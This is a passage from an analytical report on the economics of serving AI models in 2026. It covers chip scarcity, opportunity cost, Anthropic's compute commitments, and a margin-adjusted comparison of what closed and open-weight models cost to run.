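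Opportunity cost matters most to a lab that sells both expensive and cheap models. At list price, the reference task costs $3.12 on OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and $0.048 on its smallest model, GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI doesn't publish how much chip time either one uses, so suppose that Astra needs 0.2 chip-hours for the task and Luna needs 0.01:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the task | $3.12 | $0.048 |
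| Chip-hours (invented) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $15.60 | $4.80 |
| Accounting cost at $1.73 an hour | $0.35 | $0.017 |
| Opportunity cost if all chips are busy | $0.96 | $0.156 |
| Cost if the chips would be idle | $0.024 | $0.001 |

By accounting cost, both models are very profitable, with margins of 89% on Astra and 64% on Luna. But if customers are queuing for both, serving one model means giving up revenue from the other. A Luna task brings in $0.048 and uses chip time that would have earned $0.156 from Astra. An Astra task brings in $3.12 and displaces 20 Luna tasks worth $0.96 in total, so Astra is still worth serving.

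The ratio of the invented chip times matters more than the times themselves. Astra's price for the task is 65 times Luna's, so when chips are scarce, Luna is worth serving only if it uses less than 1/65 of Astra's chip time. That condition is hard to meet, yet OpenAI has kept cutting Luna's price while short of chips.

Several things could explain this. Luna may be very small. OpenAI may already be serving everyone who will pay Astra's price, in which case a Luna task displaces no other work. Chips also aren't interchangeable. A large model runs best on racks that link dozens of chips, so an older server may have no better use than running Luna. The opportunity cost of a task depends on what else its chip could be doing, which outsiders can't see.

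The alternative use of the computing power can also be a lab's own research or another of its products. DeepSeek moved its servers to research at night, so a customer's request at 3 a.m. delayed an experiment. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding assistant grew to four million a week.

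### Anthropic's expensive third quarter

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is the clearest public case of scarcity raising a lab's costs. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72. The company attributes the fall to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

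Anthropic's growth was more expensive than averages suggest. In the second quarter, it added $6.8 billion of revenue over the previous quarter and about $2.2 billion of compute expense, or $3.14 of new revenue for each new dollar of compute. In the third quarter, it added $5.4 billion of revenue and $4.3 billion of compute expense, or $1.26 per dollar. Some of the new compute will have gone to training, so these aren't the costs of serving the new customers, but growth clearly became more expensive.

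Anthropic doesn't give the size of the short-term premium, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion on compute for its $17.0 billion of revenue, but it spent $9.9 billion. If the premium accounts for the whole $1.7 billion difference, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, making the premium about 52%.

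That figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic says its underlying efficiency improved during the quarter. If the improvement was 10%, the same calculation gives a premium of 96%. Adding back the $600 million that price cuts and discounts took off revenue gives a premium of 39%. If Anthropic used more of the new capacity for training, or left some of it idle, the ratio would have fallen even without a premium.

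Assuming the 52% figure and an 80% API margin, the reference task on Claude Opus 5.5 costs Anthropic $0.31 on average. The cost is about $0.26 on long-term compute, an 83% margin on the $1.56 price, and $0.39 on short-term compute, a 75% margin. In a quarter when Anthropic was buying short-term compute to meet demand, one more task cost it closer to $0.39.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the source of the short-term compute, which Anthropic doesn't name. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. The two companies have contracts worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Part of any premium Anthropic pays may therefore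 be for the right to end the contracts at short notice.

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity through what it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures space in dedicated data centres early and waits to commit to the chips until it knows better how many it needs. If that works, serving a model will cost less even if the model and the software don't change.

### Paying for chips whether or not anyone uses them

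Long-term contracts are cheaper because the buyer takes on the risk that demand will be too low. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion from an amendment eight days later, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

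*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. Another $213.8 billion is less firm, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or because Anthropic has a right to end the contract. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only about $4.3 billion of this second amount falls due by September 2027, so most of the next year's bill is fairly certain.

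Whether this capacity turns out to be cheap or expensive per task depends on sales. Cape Fear Advisors worked out two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the same 12 months. On one, growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters. On the other, revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter. Dividing each by the $70.7 billion due gives a rough idea of the range:

| Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Total | Revenue per dollar of commitments due |
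|---|---|---|
| No growth from the third quarter | $67.8 billion | $0.96 |
| Growth keeps slowing sharply | $81.7 billion | $1.16 |
| Enough to match the third quarter's ratio | $121.6 billion | $1.72 |
| Growth stays at 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | $2.74 |

These ratios show how the same contracts could leave Anthropic either short of chips or paying for many that it can't use. They aren't forecasts of the company's accounts, because payments due differ from the expense that accountants record, a small part of the commitments isn't for compute, and Anthropic can buy more capacity or cancel some.

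Anthropic's compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) attributes the lower share to sales growing faster than the capacity the company had already committed to buy. Because that capacity is a fixed cost, a fall in sales would raise the cost per task. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company's customers can leave at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills.

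If the slow path happened, the accounting cost per task would rise while the opportunity cost fell towards zero. Anthropic would owe the money for its computing power whether or not it used it, and its suppliers may be paying for the electricity. It could then gain from serving Opus 5.5 at a small fraction of today's $1.56. Rivals with idle chips would be in the same position, so a glut could push prices well below the margin-free cost that outsiders calculate from company accounts.

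### Selling the same computing at different prices

Sellers already charge more when computing power is scarce. DeepSeek charges twice as much per token for V4.1 Flash at peak hours as off-peak. If the off-peak price covers the cost of running the model, at least half of the peak price is a charge for capacity, or profit.

Batch discounts, such as Anthropic's 50%, work similarly. The customer agrees to wait, often for up to a day, and the seller runs the job when chips are free.

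In an invented example, a host's B200 costs $1.73 an hour, or $41.52 a day, and can complete 684 reference tasks a day on GLM-5.2. Customers use all of its capacity for 12 hours and 40% for the other 12, so it completes 479 tasks at a cost of $0.087 each. The host then uses the spare capacity to run 205 batch tasks at $0.28 each, half of host A's price. These tasks bring in $57 a day, more than the chip's daily cost, and add less than a dollar of electricity.

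A batch task in this example costs $0.004 if the chip would otherwise be idle, and $0.061 if the host spreads the cost of the chip evenly over all 684 tasks. Either figure is defensible. The example doesn't assume that batch work uses half as much computing as urgent work, so a 50% discount isn't evidence that it does. Some of the saving is physical, because jobs that can wait let the seller use larger batches, which cost less per token. The rest comes from running jobs when the chip would otherwise be idle.

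Higher prices for urgent work also combine a charge for speed with a charge for priority. Generating text faster for one user takes more chip time. Moving a request to the front of the queue takes no extra chip time but makes someone else wait, so the price of priority depends entirely on how busy the chips are. Anthropic's double price for the faster version of Opus 5.5 probably covers some of each, but outsiders can't tell how much.

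Sellers of flat-rate subscriptions have no per-task price to raise, so they ration usage. Scientific American reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster during peak hours, and that it stopped some outside tools from drawing on subscription limits.

Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The question covered plan allowances as well as capacity caps. Cheap plans have allowances even when the seller has plenty of chips, so the 62% overstates the effect of scarcity. Allowances don't explain the gap between the companies as easily.

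The bill does not include the cost of waiting. If an engineer paid $70 an hour loses five minutes to a rate limit, the delay costs $5.83, almost four times the list price of the reference task on Opus 5.5.

### How scarce chips were in late 2026

Rents are the quickest measure of scarcity. These are EconoTimes' implied prices per chip-hour on 28 November:

| NVIDIA chip | Rent per hour | Change over one week | SemiAnalysis' cost to a very large owner |
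|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% | |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% | $1.22 |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% | $1.73 |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% | |

The H200 and B200 rented for more than five times what they cost a very large owner. If anyone paid those rents, the owner's margin was about 82%, as high as the margin OpenAI and Anthropic probably earn on API tokens.

Rental figures need some care, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above what customers paid. The H200 figure also looks odd, because the chip rented for 2.3 times as much as the H100 despite having the same arithmetic speed. It does have more and faster memory, which agents with long conversations need, but a 15% rise in one week suggests a thin market as well.

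Even the lowest figure shows that supply was tight. The H100 came out in 2022, and chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones replace them. But DeepSeek and Erdil both assumed a rent of $2 an hour for chips of that generation in early 2025, and by autumn 2026 customers were paying $2.74.

This happened while supply was growing fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

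Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because Li's index of chip performance, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), counts memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Memory and connections limit an agent that rereads a long history for every token.

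Demand seems to have grown even faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year, or 2.2-fold with the later figure of 4.6 for agents. The true gap could be much smaller, because the token counts cover models of all sizes, and a tenfold rise in tokens from small models needs far less than ten times the chips.

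Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. These rates exceed the growth in new capacity, so the two labs must be taking a larger share of the world's chips, paying more for each one, or both.

Memory is the main obstacle to making more chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes its availability as the bottleneck in production. Ordinary memory is also scarce. *Is the AI compute crunch here* (Alderson) reports that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Servers keep some cached conversations in ordinary memory, so the higher price raises the cost of cache reads. Alderson expects little relief before new factories open in 2028.

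Li and Bye also estimated that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Scarcity should therefore raise the price of flagship models most. Epoch AI predicted this in May, and also expected everyday users to shift to smaller models. So far the labs have cut prices for both flagship and smaller models, with the smallest cuts for flagships.

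### The chip maker's profit stays in the cost

The serving cost that remains after removing the API margin still contains other companies' profits. NVIDIA has reported gross margins above 70% in each of its last three fiscal years. If payments to NVIDIA make up half of the $1.73 that a B200 costs per hour (an assumption), about $0.61 of it is NVIDIA's gross profit. This is how GLM-5.2's cost on the reference task falls as each layer of profit comes off:

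| What the figure includes | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| Host A's price | $0.56 |
| Rent at $9.52 an hour, with no profit for the host | $0.33 |
| Cost to a very large chip owner | $0.06 |
| The same, without NVIDIA's profit | $0.04 |

Some profit remains even in the last row, since the companies that make the memory and manufacture the processors earn margins as well.

The chip maker's profit does not distort a comparison between two models that run on the same chips, obtained on the same terms, because it raises both costs in proportion. When the terms differ, the comparison is misleading. A lab with a five-year contract might pay less than half as much per chip-hour as a host that rents by the month, so the lab's model would look cheaper to run even if both models needed the same amount of computing.

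It also goes wrong when one side uses its own chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Broadcom produces them. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium. Neither pays NVIDIA's margin on them, but their customers still pay Google's or Amazon's:

| Who runs the model, and on what | Profits inside the hourly cost |
|---|---|
| A lab renting NVIDIA chips | NVIDIA's and the chip owner's |
| A host that owns NVIDIA chips | NVIDIA's |
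| Google running Gemini on TPUs | Broadcom's |
| Anthropic renting TPUs | Broadcom's and Google's |
| Anthropic renting Trainium | Amazon's and its suppliers' |

Lower profit margins don't guarantee cheaper tokens. A TPU that costs 40% less per hour than an NVIDIA chip must produce at least 60% as many tokens per hour to match the NVIDIA chip's cost per token. The output of both TPUs and AMD's chips depends heavily on how well engineers have tuned the software.

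The public contracts are too vague to show which chips are cheaper. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, which lists Anthropic's main deals as of the spring, the company promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. That works out to about $2 billion per gigawatt per year. Tunguz estimated Anthropic's costs at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, so $2 billion is almost certainly not the price of Trainium. More likely, the $100 billion is a minimum and Amazon will deliver the 5 gigawatts gradually.

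Scarcity also shrinks Google's advantage in using its own chips, once opportunity cost is counted. While customers like Anthropic, which has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, are waiting for capacity, Google can't rent out the TPUs it uses for Gemini. Gemini's accounting cost may be very low, but its opportunity cost includes the cloud margin that Google gives up. Google is making more chips to ease the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, with twice the total computing power.

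### Chinese labs under export controls

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where computing power is much scarcer than in the United States, partly because the US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI also studied a large Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

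Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of restricted chips to China through Malaysia. At the $43,800 per chip assumed above, that would be about 70,000 chips, less than a tenth of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. This route may be narrowing. EconoTimes reported in late November that NVIDIA had told manufacturers to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as the US tightened its export controls.

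A chip shortage in China should raise the prices Chinese developers charge. Z.ai raised its prices in February 2026, and its usage still grew. A chip shortage could explain this, but Z.ai's models had also just become much better, which could explain it too.

Other hosts' prices for GLM-5.2 are weak evidence on whether its price reflects its quality or Z.ai's supply of chips. If quality were the only reason for the high price, independent hosts could charge as much as Z.ai does, but Host A charges a third less for the reference task. This is consistent with Z.ai having fewer or less efficient chips than its rivals abroad. Slower domestic chips could also partly explain why Z.ai's API margin was only 24.6%. However, some customers may pay more to buy from the company that made the model.

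Hosts outside China can buy or rent the NVIDIA chips that Z.ai can't, so China's chip shortage doesn't limit their ability to run models Z.ai has already released. That shortage therefore doesn't raise prices for their customers in Europe or the United States, but the global shortage does, because these hosts compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same chips. At November's rents, a new host of GLM-5.2 would have had to keep its servers busy 60% of the time to match host A's price.

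Hosts can't relieve the shortage of computing power for training new models. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot AI's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Hosts don't fund training either, and the more of Z.ai's users they serve, the less revenue Z.ai has to spend on chips for its next model. If the next models come late, buyers will still be able to run today's open-weight models cheaply, but those models will fail more often than newer closed ones on hard tasks, which will raise their cost per success.

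## The comparison recalculated without margins

Multiplying a model's price by (1 − margin) gives an estimate of what it costs to run. Doing this for two models and dividing one result by the other gives:

cost ratio = price ratio × (1 − closed margin) / (1 − open margin)

The part after the price ratio is a multiplier, which shows how much of the price gap is left once both margins are gone:

| Closed seller's margin | Open seller's margin 0% | Open seller's margin 30% | Open seller's margin 60% |
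|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The median closed model on OpenRouter has a list price 5.6 times that of the median open-weight model, according to The Stochastic Parrot. If margins are 85% on closed models and 30% on open-weight ones, the median closed model costs only 1.2 times as much to run, and the 95% interval around the price ratio becomes 0.8 to 1.9. At those margins, a closed model priced 4.7 times as high as an open-weight one costs the same to run. If the margin on closed models is 70% instead, the median closed model costs 2.4 times as much to run.

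That calculation still compares all closed models with all open-weight ones, whatever they can do and however many tokens they use. Comparing the cost of a finished task takes five steps:

1. Choose two models of about the same ability, at effort settings where their abilities match.
2. Run both on the same tasks, and record the tokens of each kind and the share of attempts that succeed.
3. Apply each seller's prices to the tokens and divide by the success rate, which gives the price per success.
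4. Multiply each result by (1 − that seller's margin).
5. Adjust for what each seller pays for an hour on a comparable chip.

The last step matters because a lab with cheap long-term contracts can have a low running cost even if its model needs a lot of computing. Dividing each cost by the seller's hourly chip price leaves the chip time:

chip-time ratio = cost ratio × (open seller's chip-hour price / closed seller's chip-hour price)

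If the closed lab pays $2.50 an hour for chips and the open seller pays $4.00 (both invented figures), a cost ratio of 1.0 means the closed model uses 1.6 times as much chip time as the open one.

### Claude Opus 5.5 against Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. Moonshot began selling it in October and released the weights on 4 November. Its list price is the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's from OpenAI and half of Claude Opus 5.5's, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted on launch day.

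Opus 5.5 is a reasonable closed model to compare with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is further behind two stronger closed models released in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which both use version 4.3.2 of the company's Intelligence Index. The last row is for the reference task of 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cache reads, and 20,000 output tokens.

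| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input / output price per million | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | 2.0 |
| Cache-read price per million | $0.20 | $0.20 | 1.0 |
| Index score | 58 | 55 | |
| Output tokens, whole index | 260 million | 150 million | 1.7 |
| Price per index task | $5.98 | $2.11 | 2.8 |
| Reference task | $1.56 | $0.96 | 1.6 |

The price ratio is 1.6, 2.0 or 2.8, depending on how it is measured. The reference task gives the smallest ratio because it consists mostly of cache reads, for which both sellers charge the same, and assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. On the index, Opus 5.5 wrote 1.7 times as much output as Kimi. Output also made up a larger share of its bill than on the reference task, about $5,200 of $8,708. The index ratio is the better measure because it includes each model's own token use.

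This is the ratio of 2.8 after both margins come out:

| Anthropic's margin | Moonshot's margin 0% | Moonshot's margin 30% | Moonshot's margin 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 85% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Evidence suggests that closed labs' API margins are 70% to 90%, with 80% as a middle value, and that sellers of open-weight models have margins of 25% to 50%. Across those ranges, Opus 5.5 costs 0.4 to 1.7 times as much per task to run as Kimi. With margins of 80% for Opus and 30% for Kimi, it costs 0.8 times as much.

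The same calculation applies to the reference task. With cache reads at the usual tenth of the input price, the task costs $1.92 on a model priced at $4 and $20. Removing a 70% margin leaves $0.58, and removing an 85% margin leaves $0.29. Opus 5.5 has a lower price for cache reads, so the task costs $1.56, which falls to $0.47 or $0.23 without the same margins. Kimi's price of $0.96 falls to $0.67 without a 30% margin and $0.38 without a 60% margin.

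The margin in the 60% column is plausible for K3.1 Pro, even though the model is open-weight. Based on SemiAnalysis' hardware tests, running the reference task on the older Kimi K3 costs a very large chip owner $0.08 to $0.23 at full load, or $0.15 to $0.46 at half load. If K3.1 Pro costs the same to run, Moonshot's margin at a price of $0.96 would be between 52% and 92%.

Hosts' prices suggest a lower margin. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 sellers of Kimi K3 in early October. The three with the lowest input prices charged $0.65 to $0.70 per million input tokens, but $13 to $15 per million for output and $0.22 to $0.45 for cache reads. At those prices, the reference task would have cost $0.81 to $1.25. The cheapest of the three took 58 seconds to start replying and then wrote 7 tokens per second. If these hosts had margins of 80%, rivals should have undercut them. But the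 hosts may have paid much more for chips than SemiAnalysis assumes. A large owner of NVIDIA B300s can run the task for about $0.21 at full load. Late-November rents for the similar B200 were 5.5 times the owner's cost. At rents that high, the task would cost about $1.10, leaving little margin at any of these prices.

Moonshot's chips may also be expensive, since US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. If Moonshot pays twice as much as Anthropic for the same computing, Opus 5.5 costs 0.8 times as much to run as Moonshot's model but uses 1.6 times as much chip time. Anthropic would then spend less per task, even though Moonshot's model is more efficient.

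### Are the two models really matched?

Three points on an index is a small gap, and other evidence also puts the models close together. Raschka uses a different scale from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which is designed to compare models released at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

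The gap is much larger on newer tests. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 scored 58 again, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46. Kimi did worst on hard knowledge and reasoning questions (37% against 68% for Opus 5.5) and on scientific research in a terminal (34% against 59%). But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it had the highest score of any model, 67%.

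Private tests make it harder for developers to train on similar questions, which may explain part of the fall. But version 5 also swapped in harder tasks, which might have widened the gap even if they had been public. Kimi K3 had already come second among all models in Artificial Analysis's July test on AA-Briefcase, a private set of long office tasks.

The most detailed study of how open-weight models catch up is *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (SemiAnalysis, August 2026). They argue that a single set of benchmarks can't measure the gap over several years, because developers improve on each benchmark until nearly every model does well and it no longer distinguishes them. They therefore divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests. Within an era, they scored models relative to the best result, set to 100, and weighted the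 tests equally. They then measured how long an open-weight model took to match the era's first leading closed model.

| Era | Tests used | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K (school maths), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA (facts), MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
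| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Harder exams, including AIME (competition maths) and Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, 2025 onwards | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus (web research), τ³-banking (customer service), DeepSWE (software engineering) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months run between GPT-3.5 Turbo's release to developers in March 2023 and Llama 3.1's release in July 2024. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that this interval halves with each era.

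That trend has three points, and the third depends on a judgement. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, but they started the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by about 30% between the last two eras, rather than by half.

The study also measures how long open-weight models take to match the first model of an era, by which time the closed labs have released better ones. Raschka instead measures how old the matching closed score is on the day an open-weight model comes out. This was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag was shorter for Llama than for Kimi K3 two years later. Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks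 models can complete, and quotes a similar figure of four months from Epoch AI.

All of these lags start from public release dates, but a closed lab has its model before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Fable, they estimate the delay at about 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February.

SemiAnalysis mainly warns that benchmark scores overstate how close the models are in practice. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' composite, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, but mostly to benchmarks imperfectly reflecting real work. Developers can also raise scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely resemble them.

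If that is right, comparing Opus 5.5 with Kimi by their scores is unfair to Opus 5.5, because Kimi would fail more often than its score suggests, and each failure raises its cost per success. If Kimi succeeded four times for every five successes by Opus, the cost ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.65.

Models with similar average results can also differ in cost per success on easy and hard tasks. In Arize's July test, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 had nearly identical overall pass rates and costs per success. But Kimi solved 100% of attempts at easy tasks and 32% at hard ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 69% and 51%. At each model's average cost per attempt, GPT-5.5's price per success was 1.4 times Kimi's on easy tasks and 0.6 times on hard ones. These ratios are rough because attempts at hard tasks probably cost more than average for both models.

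The models can also be matched by score using Opus's effort settings. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. Kimi scored 46, about halfway between, and a rough interpolation suggests Opus would cost $3 to $5 per task at that score. Version 5 is also more expensive to run, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. If Kimi's cost rose by the same factor, it would be $3.50 to $4.00 per task, and Opus would cost 0.7 to 1.5 times as much as Kimi rather than 2.8 times. Much of the price gap in the first comparison may therefore be the cost of Opus's last dozen points, which Kimi doesn't reach on these tests.

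### A cheap closed model against a cheap open one

For the cheapest models, Arize's test provides both token use and success rates. At July prices, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $0.063 per success and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b cost $0.054, a ratio of 1.2. Flash-Lite passed 48% of attempts at medium tasks and 8% at hard ones, compared with 32% and 14% for gpt-oss-120b. Overall, Flash-Lite passed 40% and gpt-oss-120b passed 33%, a difference about as large as the choice of tasks could produce by chance.

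At autumn prices, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are the closest pair, costing $0.048 and $0.047 for the reference task when DeepSeek charges its off-peak rate. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and succeed equally often.

The margin on cheap closed models is much harder to pin down than the margin on flagships. OpenAI probably kept 70% to 90% of Luna's price in June, and far less after it cut the price in July and again in September. The table holds the open seller's margin at 30% and varies the closed one:

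| Closed seller's margin | Flash-Lite / gpt-oss-120b, per success | GPT-6 Luna / DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reference task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rows from 0% to 50% are the most plausible for Luna at its current price, so it probably costs between 0.7 and 1.4 times as much to run as DeepSeek's model. A 50% margin on the open model would raise the top of that range to 2.0. Removing the margins can easily widen the gap, because the closed seller may now have the lower margin.

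Flash-Lite could rank anywhere in the table. Google hadn't made a price cut like Luna's, so Flash-Lite's July price may have included a high margin. But Google also runs its models on its own chips and hasn't published what they cost.

DeepSeek charges twice as much for the task at peak hours, roughly $0.09, but the computing doesn't change. If the off-peak margin is 30%, the peak margin is about 65%. Using 30% for both would wrongly make the same model look twice as expensive to run at peak hours.

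### Which input matters most

The table below starts from the flagship pair at margins of 80% and 30%, where Opus 5.5 costs 0.8 times as much to run per task as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It then changes one thing at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model in the pair | GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Closed seller's margin | 90% to 70% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Chip-hour price (ratio in chip time) | Closed lab pays 1.5 times, to half, what Moonshot pays | 0.5 to 1.6 |
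| Open seller's margin | 0% to 60% | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Token use | Same tokens for both, to tokens used on the index | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Kimi's success rate relative to Opus 5.5 | 79% to 100% | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The choice of closed model changes the answer about elevenfold, more than any other input. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list price as Kimi, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put its cost per task at $0.72, about a third of Kimi's $2.11. Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra, which Willison lists at 53, so Sol is about as far below Kimi on that index as Opus 5.5 is above Kimi. On version 5 of the index, however, Sol is 9 points ahead of Kimi.

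Sol is therefore cheaper per task than Kimi before margins are removed. Even if OpenAI sold Sol at cost, it would cost more to run than Kimi only if Moonshot kept more than 66% of its price. The closed model appears far cheaper to run than Kimi if the comparison uses Sol, but about the same if it uses Fable 5.1, and published scores make either choice defensible. The Fable figure is an estimate based on its version 5 price of $13.04 per task, which is 30% more than that of Opus 5.5.

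OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol at the same list price. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the models on the frontier of best scores at each cost were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's.

Of the inputs that aren't public, the closed margin affects the result most. Raising it from 70% to 90% cuts the estimated cost of closed models by two thirds. The open margin would have to rise from 0% to 67% to change the ratio by the same factor.

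The range for token use is narrow only because the table covers one pair of models at one setting. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but about the same per coding task, because it used a third of the tokens. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's largest model, has a list price 20% below Fable 5.1's and a bigger cache discount, but it cost $26.54 per version 5 task in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, twice as much as Fable 5.1. A new release can therefore make a cost ratio out of date even when prices hardly change.

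### Objections to removing the margin

Buyers pay the API price whatever it costs Anthropic to serve the model, so the price per success from the third step is the right figure for a purchasing decision. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens, found that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, while closed models still took nearly three quarters of spending. Together, these shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much for an average closed token as for an average open one.

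A buyer planning years ahead can use margins to see which prices have room to fall. A lab with an 80% margin could halve its price and still have a 60% margin, while a host with a 30% margin would lose money if it did the same.

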